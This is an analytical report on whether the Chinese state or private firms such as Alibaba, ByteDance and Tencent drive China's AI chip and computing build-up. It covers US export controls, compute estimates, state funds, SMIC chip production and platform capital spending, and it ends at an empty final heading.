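# State funding and private firms in China's AI chip and computing build-up

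## Where China's AI compute comes from and what "driving" it means

Chinese companies train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. Analysts disagree about who is responsible for the growth of this processing capacity, known as compute. Some credit the Chinese state, which funds chip factories and computing centres. Others credit private internet and cloud companies, chiefly Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which spend their own money on chips. A third group doubts that anyone can separate the state's role from that of the companies.

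US export controls either forbid sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a licence for them. What Chinese firms and ministries could buy or build therefore depended on the rules at the time.

### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, announced the first broad set on 7 October 2022. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim as cutting China off from high-end chips and the equipment and know-how to make them. The rules restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 roughly the same, slowed their links, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

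A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS tightened the rules because, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, it found that China could still buy chips that trained models almost as well as the best chips did. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped H20 sales too, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed the decision and offered licences. But according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it.

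Much the same happened with the more powerful H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that President Trump allowed its sale to approved Chinese customers in December 2025 in return for a 25% surcharge. The rule that followed in January (Federal Register, 2026) capped shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half the volume going to US users. Within days, Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials summoned technology firms and told them not to buy the chips unless absolutely necessary, according to Reuters sources cited in Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026). By mid-May, Nvidia had sold no H200s to the ten Chinese companies Washington had cleared.

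Brookings concluded in June that US chipmakers had lost the Chinese market for good, which may still prove right, although some sales went ahead over the following months. In July Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases, which analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw as temporary relief for firms short of training capacity. A US official told Congress on 14 July that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case Chinese import licences. Each firm's US allowance was thought to be 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper products, the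 chip generation that includes the H200, came to $2.4 billion in its third quarter. The sales then stopped, and on 17 November the company told analysts that its forecast included no more of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

All of these rules covered shipments of chips, not the renting of computing power. BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in Malaysia, which is known as remote access. On 31 May 2026, BIS narrowed this option with guidance that chips for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence wherever the subsidiary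 is located, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Chinese firms could still rent from a foreign owner.

The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 goes after the renting itself. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

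- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across linked sites. The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the line falls at roughly 760 H100s.
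- Data centres that already serve such customers above that line have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the end customer is, with an exemption for companies that have their headquarters in the US.

The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That could matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. It is unknown how many licences BIS will grant, and in early December 2026 more than two months of the 90 days remained.

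### The H100-equivalent

A country's AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so its total compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents, so a million H20s count as about 150,000.

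Peak arithmetic speed only sometimes limits a chip's performance. Training a model keeps the arithmetic units busy, but running a finished model for users (inference) often leaves them idle while the chip reads the model's parameters from memory to produce each word. Performance then depends on memory bandwidth, which is about 4 terabytes per second for the H20 and 3.35 for the H100. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100s by arithmetic but would count as about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth, eight times as many. The bandwidth figure is too high, because serving many users at once makes arithmetic speed matter more, but the arithmetic figure is clearly too low for inference.

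Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy the H20 in early 2025, according to Brookings, so any total in H100-equivalents understates the capacity these private firms acquired for serving users.

### How much compute, and by which route

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026. It estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI puts the cumulative output of the leading chip designers at 20 million, so China would have access to about 14% of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk added up separate estimates of the compute that reached Chinese users by each of four routes.

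| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' filings and Epoch AI data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation built on reported cases |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI data |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation built on known overseas projects |

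The estimate for legal imports is the most certain. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, and after 2022 they sold chips in China that were made only for that market, so their accounts show fairly directly what went there. The H20 makes up nearly half of the legally imported compute, even at its low performance rating, and the H800 makes up another quarter.

The figures for Chinese chips are the next most reliable. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000, from about 1.25 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second, with 470,000 much weaker chips that add only 70,500. Whether the chips perform as their makers advertise is more doubtful than how many exist.

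ChinaTalk had to estimate the other two routes with a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, draws from those ranges at random many thousands of times, and reports how the totals spread out. The smuggling figure is the sum of 140,000 for 2024, taken from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and a simulated 312,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. A 30% increase from one news story suggests that the figure is not very reliable.

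Remote access is the largest part, and ChinaTalk calls it the "mother of all uncertainties". The simulation uses ranges for known overseas clusters that serve Chinese firms, most of them in Southeast Asia, and applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk's claim that long-distance delays probably rule this capacity out for large training runs seems doubtful, because the chips in a training run exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the engineers' distance from them matters little. One reader made this objection under the article and suggested that rules against sending Chinese user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

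The two firmer parts make up slightly less than half of the total. A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, gives some support for the rest. Corvino independently estimated demand, meaning the compute China would need to train and serve the models it actually has, and also reached roughly 2.8 million. Some of that agreement may be luck because the error bars are so wide, and ChinaTalk is confident of its own number only to within an order of magnitude.

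The count excludes the H200s that arrived in 2026. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in quarterly sales amounts to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 3% of the total. The November rule could have a much larger effect in the opposite direction, since it applies to the route that supplies over a third of the total.

### Who owns the main actors

ChinaTalk sorts chips by how they reached Chinese users but does not say whether a ministry or a company is behind them. Finding that out requires looking at the organisations involved.

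China's state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build and run computing centres across the country. The central government owns their parent groups. SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, has mixed ownership. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and its large shareholders include state investors such as the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund.

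Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips and relies on SMIC to make them, is formally owned by its employees. A trade union committee holds nearly all the shares on their behalf, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds around 1%. No state body is a registered shareholder. The employees' stakes entitle them to a share of the profits but give them little direct control, so outsiders have long argued over who controls the company.

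The platforms are privately owned. Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies with shareholders around the world, and ByteDance belongs to its founders, employees and outside investors. When Epoch AI lists "China" as an owner of compute, it means companies based in the country, and it warns readers that this does not mean government ownership.

### What "driving" could mean

Much of the disagreement over whether the state or the private sector "drives" Chinese compute comes from different uses of the word. It can refer to who pays, who owns or uses the chips, or who decides what gets bought and built, and these are often different parties.

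Private firms and the state can both help pay for the same chips. If ByteDance buys a server full of Ascend chips with its own money, a tally of capital spending (money that goes into long-lived assets such as chips and data centres) will record a private purchase. But SMIC made the chips in factories that state investors helped pay for, and that subsidy shows up in different accounts. Anyone who adds up only one kind of spending will find that kind of actor to be the main funder.

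When compute is rented, its owner and its user are different. For example, a state telecom operator may own a computing centre whose customers are private AI companies. Epoch AI assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, regardless of who trains models on it. ChinaTalk counts foreign-owned chips as China's if Chinese firms use them remotely. Both conventions are reasonable, but they give very different totals. Legal imports and Chinese chips, the two parts that Epoch AI's method would count, come to less than 1.4 million H100-equivalents, about half of ChinaTalk's total.

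Deciding is the hardest of these to measure, and the H200 is the clearest case. In the first half of 2026 the platforms had the money and, in several cases, American permission to buy. Brookings thinks they would have been "delighted" to get more US chips. Chinese officials kept the chips out anyway, then let some in, and the platforms had to adjust their spending. But Beijing did not have full control, because the platforms could still rent compute abroad and Washington decided which US chips were on offer. In this sense the US government also drives Chinese compute, mostly by blocking sales.

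## The case that the state drives it

The argument that the state drives the build-up starts with China's domestic chips, which have become more important because US export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, that smuggling chips and renting compute abroad help, but that new US rules could cut off either. They argue that China can match the scale of American compute only if it builds a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain.

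Building a chip industry takes decades, and much of the work loses money for years. CSIS's *The United States Cannot Win the Twenty-First-Century Innovation Race* describes a Chinese model that combines long-term state investment with a protected home market and does not depend on quarterly profits. But the state counts as the driver only if it paid for something that private companies would not have. If they would have built the chip factories anyway, public money only replaced theirs.

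*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and SCSP, makes a similar argument about data centres, calling the building boom a state-driven campaign and "not a market trend". Strider sells strategic intelligence, and SCSP is a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms like Alibaba and ByteDance to use the results. In an earlier article in Jamestown's journal *China Brief* (2025), Johnson argued that private AI firms such as DeepSeek increasingly take on "quasi-public obligations" in return for capital, contracts and data.

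### The Big Fund

The Big Fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $95 billion in all. Fortune (2024) reported that the finance ministry holds the largest stake in the third phase, and that state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments also hold stakes. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives a broader estimate of $150 billion in public money for the chip industry since the mid-2010s.

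The fund buys shares in companies, which can work as a subsidy. A company that issues new shares gets cash it never has to repay and owes no interest on. A private buyer would want a return high enough to make up for the risk. If the state accepts less, the difference is a subsidy, although the company's accounts don't show it. The second phase's largest single investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Suppose a private investor would have wanted 12% a year on that money and the fund accepted 3%. The subsidy would then be $135 million a year.

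It is less clear that the state is paying "at a loss". The fund's second phase owns nearly 9% of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the first two phases own about 23% of YMTC, which makes flash memory. CXMT listed its shares in July 2026, after a worldwide shortage had pushed up memory prices, and YMTC had 13% of the world flash market early in the year, according to Goujon and colleagues. Naura, a toolmaker that the first phase backed, overtook Tokyo Electron and the American firm KLA in late 2025 to become the third-largest supplier of chipmaking equipment in China, excluding lithography. The fund may well profit from all three investments. If so, the state's contribution was to invest early and wait ten years, which few private investors do.

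Beijing had help from local governments. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, credits them with building up the champions: Hefei nurtured CXMT, Wuhan nurtured YMTC, and Shenzhen backed the toolmaker SiCarrier.

The third phase has turned away from chip factories. According to TrendForce, it targets advanced packaging (joining several pieces of silicon and memory into one chip), equipment and materials, and AI chips. Two years after the fund's launch, the two deals for which TrendForce gives amounts total 750 million yuan, about 0.2% of the fund. The larger, at 450 million yuan, went to a maker of equipment for stacking memory. TrendForce also lists investments in three AI computing companies, YunSilicon, TsingMicro and Beijing Aijieko Xin, but gives no amounts. The list does not include Huawei or Alibaba's T-Head, which together account for 85% of the Chinese-made compute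 in ChinaTalk's count.

The Big Fund has also contributed to a separate $8.2 billion state AI fund, which the industry and finance ministries set up in January 2025, according to Maginative's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy*. But the Big Fund has affected AI compute mostly through factories, tools and memory, and very little through the firms that design AI chips.

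### How SMIC makes Ascend chips

Lithography equipment and memory are the hard bottlenecks in Chinese AI chipmaking, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). Lithography machines use light to print a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC's older machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long to print the finest lines in one exposure.

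SMIC gets around this with multipatterning, which splits the pattern for a single layer across several masks and prints them one after another, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra exposure takes time and money, and a small misalignment can ruin the chip. The method also limits how densely SMIC can pack transistors. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million per square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

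A second problem is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. SMIC's yields on its advanced processes are poor, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, partly because the Ascend is large and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. If the larger die had a yield of 30%, the smaller one would yield about 48%, and more of them would fit on each wafer.

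It is therefore very uncertain how many chips SMIC can make. Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2027 it could produce enough dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips, using their most pessimistic yield and assuming that a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity goes to these chips. With a 50% yield and half of the capacity, the estimate rises above 6 million. Doubling the share of capacity would only double output, so their most pessimistic yield must be about 20%.

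The government has intervened in how SMIC allocates its AI chip production and has put Huawei first, according to a report that OODA Loop summarised. CSIS traces Huawei's privileged position to March 2023, when the government reportedly placed Huawei, SMIC and two chip-equipment makers at the centre of its effort to make China self-reliant in chips.

Memory supply currently limits Huawei's chip output more than SMIC's production does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in December 2024 the US banned its sale to China. By then, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with memory from several sources.

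| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM, smuggled |

Half of the Huawei chips do not use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and another third depend on foreign supplies of it. Together the chips equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. But that is more than the 701,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to all the Ascend chips in its count, so one year's production could more than double Huawei's contribution to Chinese compute. Huawei may struggle to sustain that output. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would not reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year until 2028. Even that depends on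 CXMT, which planned to start mass production of a recent generation of HBM in 2026 and has yet to prove that it can deliver.

Many early Ascend chips contained silicon from Taiwan, which complicates the case that the state drives the build-up. When analysts took apart a 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. DeepSeek's researchers rated this chip at 60% of an H100, according to the think tank CFR. Public investment in SMIC did not help produce the TSMC dies, so some of the chips ChinaTalk counts as Chinese are Chinese only in design.

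The reply is that Huawei can't do this again on the same scale. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026 and expects the Ascend 950 to rely far more on SMIC. I find this convincing for the next few years, but the objection still holds for the compute China already has.

SMIC also still depends on foreign machines. Goujon and colleagues write that foreign suppliers hold about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing the machines SMIC already has.

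### East Data West Computing

The state's other large effort is building data centres to house the chips. Beijing launched East Data West Computing in February 2022 to process data from the rich east in western regions, which have plenty of renewable energy and cooler weather (ICDS, *More Than Meets the AI*, 2025). The plan covers ten clusters of data centres in eight hubs. By August 2024 the government had invested 44 billion yuan, and total investment had passed 200 billion, according to Stokols's *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (2025).

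Direct government money therefore made up at most about a fifth of the total. State-owned companies supplied some of the rest. All three state telecom operators have data centres in Guizhou, one of the western hubs, and Stokols doubts that the most remote hubs will attract much investment from anyone else. But Tencent, Huawei and Apple have also built in Guizhou, which offered data centres five-year tax exemptions.

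Local governments also help pay for the use of compute. Strider and SCSP report that Shanghai covers 10% of the rent for companies that train large models on computing resources in the city, and that in 2023 Hangzhou announced 50 million yuan a year to help small and medium-sized firms buy compute.

Other rules guarantee customers for Chinese chips. On 5 November 2025 Beijing ordered all state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). Since January 2026, government buyers have also had to favour domestic products, including digital infrastructure, which in effect creates a protected market (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, 2026). Some local governments discount electricity for data centres that run on Chinese chips, which partly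 offsets those chips' higher power use.

The national totals often cited with this argument are little help in measuring the state's share, because they appear to include private capacity. Strider and SCSP identified 207 AI data centres, 106 of them operating, but counted any centre owned by a Chinese organisation, public or private. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) put China's AI computing capacity at 1.88 million PFLOPS at the end of March 2026. (One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If this refers to 16-bit operations, it equals roughly 1.9 million H100s, each of which performs about one PFLOPS. That is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's estimates give for chips inside China, including those of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

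### Idle centres

Critics reply that much of what the state encouraged sits idle. In the ChinaTalk article *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, Irene and Nick cite a state newspaper's account of a computing centre 20 kilometres outside a western city. Less than half of its rack space was in use, the installed servers ran at under 30% of capacity, and the centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate. The newspaper counted nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation across China by late 2024, with almost 400 more planned or under construction, and complained of "blindly constructed" systems. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* blames speculative building and rivalry between local governments.

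Irene and Nick also question the reason for building data centres in the west. Planners justified it by the cost of electricity, which can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But chips and construction cost far more than operations, and electricity is only about 5% of the three-year cost of a large AI data centre. Companies have mostly preferred to build near the eastern cities, and Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu are the provinces with the most capacity.

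Defenders can point to Qingyang, a hub in Gansu province. It now has 11 data centres with more than 140,000 PFLOPS of capacity already in use, according to Jiemian's *When power meets computing*. That is about 7% of the national total that CGTN gives. The government has also responded to the waste with a new plan to pool compute nationally so that existing hardware is used more, as Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. The western centres are also meant to absorb surplus wind and solar power, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, although an idle data centre does not absorb much of it.

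One empty centre and one busy city are too little evidence to establish a national utilisation rate. Servers can also sit idle during a shortage of compute, because many are the wrong kind. In March 2026 a newspaper under the industry ministry, which Irene and Nick cite, reported that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing, which is of little use for training AI models. The idle centres are good evidence that the state chose some sites and equipment badly, and that announced capacity overstates what AI developers can use.

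### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and at least 80% of the chips would be Chinese.

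Trivium China noted in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, when they projected that new data infrastructure would bring in about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium also called the sum "peanuts". It works out at roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest US cloud companies were due to spend $760 billion in 2026.

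Trivium is probably right that the number is old, but a projection of total investment doesn't put state companies in charge of most of the data centres or reserve most of the chip orders for Chinese makers, as the plan does. The comparison with the US shows how far behind China is in spending, but judging who drives the build-out within China requires comparing the $60 billion with what Chinese private companies spend.

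The plan may also run short of chips before it runs short of money. If half of each year's $60 billion went on chips, and 80% of that on Chinese ones, the plan would need 1.2 million chips a year at $20,000 each, Epoch AI's assumed price for an Ascend 950DT. That is four fifths of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and private companies are ordering Ascend chips too.

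## The case that private firms drive it

Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says that privately owned platforms dominate Chinese AI and that the state telecom operators' AI data centres are less well used than those of competitors with Nvidia chips, but gives no utilisation figures. Yang's explanation, quoted by Tomás in *China’s reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*, is that customers wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and need a lot of time to move it to Chinese chips. Yang also thinks the 2 trillion yuan plan could give the state operators a central role, but expects them to fill their centres first with work from hospitals, transport and smart-city projects that the government pays for.

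Private firms also build most of the leading models, including Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed, Moonshot's Kimi and the models of DeepSeek and Tencent. The state operators train models too. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 China Telecom released one with 285 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. But Meituan, a private food-delivery company, says it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips for its own model.

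For years these firms barely needed the state's chip programme to train models. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western chips.

### What the platforms spend

Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan in July to September 2026, 60% more than a year earlier (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). It was higher in the previous quarter, and the two quarters totalled more than 118 billion yuan (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). At that pace, Alibaba would use up its three-year budget of 380 billion yuan in about 19 months. Some of the increase went on ordinary processors for AI agents and on more expensive components, so Alibaba's AI compute probably grew more slowly than its spending.

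Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the same quarter, up 527%, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). The percentage is so large partly because Tencent had spent only about 13 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025. A better guide is its total for the first nine months of 2026, which Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) puts at 166.2 billion yuan, up 179%.

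ByteDance was discussing a budget of up to $70 billion for 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, and perhaps $100 billion for 2027, according to press reports summarised by 丁 (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. As recently as November 2025, Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) had forecast just over $70 billion for all the top Chinese internet firms combined. The ByteDance figures come from unnamed sources, and the company is not listed.

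| Spender | Figure | Yearly rate in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion under discussion for 2026 | Up to 470 billion |
| Reported state plan | 2 trillion yuan over five years | 400 billion |
| Tencent | 166.2 billion yuan, January–September 2026 | About 220 billion |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan, July–September 2026 | About 200 billion |

Alibaba alone is spending at about half the rate implied by the state plan, which was still a draft in June. Alibaba and Tencent together already match that rate, even without ByteDance, whose figure is less certain. The comparison is rough because the companies' totals also include land, ordinary servers and sites abroad.

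The money comes largely from profits, shareholders and banks. ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan, coordinated by Citigroup and JPMorgan, at 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark dollar rate. It had asked for $20 billion, but the banks offered more than $30 billion. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI.

The companies are also accepting lower profits and cash flow. ByteDance's net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion in the first half of the year as its AI spending rose (TechNode, *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion*, 2026). Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for compute. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI compute to earn back its cost within three years. This is a commercial calculation,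 and the wait is much shorter than the Big Fund's.

Lee (2026), in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, is more sceptical, arguing that the government and state-owned companies play a bigger part in China than in the US. Lee cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was only $12.4 billion in China, against $285.9 billion in the US. But the Chinese figure can't include the platforms' capital spending, since Tencent spent about as much in a single quarter of 2026. Lee also gives an estimate that China's major technology companies will have capital spending of $118 billion in 2026, about 15% of what their American counterparts will spend. Chinese private firms spend far less than American ones, but this doesn't show that they spend less than the Chinese state.

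Lee's other point, that private spending depends on profits, is stronger. Alibaba's net profit fell by 75% in April to June while its capital spending rose by 75%. A company can't keep that up for many years, whereas a state can pay for unprofitable data centres for much longer.

### Four ways to get chips

Chinese customers bought Nvidia's chips legally while each model was on sale. By ChinaTalk's count, they bought about 198,000 A100s before the first controls of October 2022. They then bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before those were banned too, and about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025. According to Blablová and Rahman, roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. They name ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies with large Nvidia orders.

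The H200 never became a stockpile on that scale, because deliveries began only in the summer of 2026 and had stopped again by November.

Remote access to data centres abroad lets Chinese firms use Nvidia chips that US rules keep out of China. ByteDance has a cluster with the American firm Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. That cluster is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access. ByteDance has also worked with Nvidia through a provider called Aolani Cloud. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and Goldman Sachs reported plans for Chinese data centres in the Middle East and Latin America.

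In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank cited by Chan, estimated that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. It made this estimate a month before the US rule on renting.

ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled compute is about as large as its estimate for legal imports, but far less certain. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in a single quarter of 2025. It is unclear how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. ChinaTalk's total doesn't show who ended up with the chips, so it is weak evidence for the role of the big platforms.

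Alibaba's T-Head designs the Zhenwu chips, and Baidu's Kunlunxin designs the Kunlun line. ChinaTalk counts 200,000 Kunlunxin chips, which together with T-Head's chips amount to only 96,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of China's compute.

Alibaba expects most of its new AI compute after 2027 to come from its chip unit, T-Head, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). In August it began renting out large linked systems of its Zhenwu M890 chips, which can run models with over 2 trillion parameters. The next chip, the V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027.

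### Private demand for Chinese chips

Private firms have also become large buyers of Chinese chips made by other companies. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, they would cost $3.2 billion. The order equals half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It would be ten times the 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors the company had in July. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce the chips.

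DeepSeek has a commercial reason to buy Ascend chips. Chi and Xu, writing in the state newspaper Global Times, report that one chip running DeepSeek's models brings in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip running constantly would earn back its price in under seven weeks, not counting electricity, networking and staff. Even much lower earnings would make the purchase worthwhile.

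DeepSeek wants the new chips only for inference, not for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips in inference but eight to ten in training the most advanced models. In training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so a slow or broken one can hold up the rest. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

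Meituan's model, LongCat-2.0, is the main evidence that a private firm can do without Nvidia. Cunningham checked whether the claim is plausible. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Meituan used more than 35 trillion tokens, so:

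6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, the rate Huawei reported for a smaller training run, and allows for time lost to breakdowns. On those assumptions, 50,000 chips would finish the run in about 33 days.

Meituan could have done it, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it did. It has not published how long the run took, how efficiently the chips worked or how often they failed. The finished model is also well behind the best ones. Meituan's description of the chips' memory suggests something like Huawei's Ascend 910B, and TSMC in Taiwan is thought to have made more than 2 million of the dies for that chip, so the cluster may not be fully domestic.

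ByteDance says it has also trained a series of its open models on Chinese chips, and the platforms plan to buy more. Tencent expects its payments to stay near their peak through 2027 and is adding capacity from Chinese suppliers. Leading model developers have indicated they will adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, according to a brokerage report cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Most public information about 2027 concerns budgets, though, and it is hard to tell how many Chinese chips the platforms have ordered.

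### Can it last?

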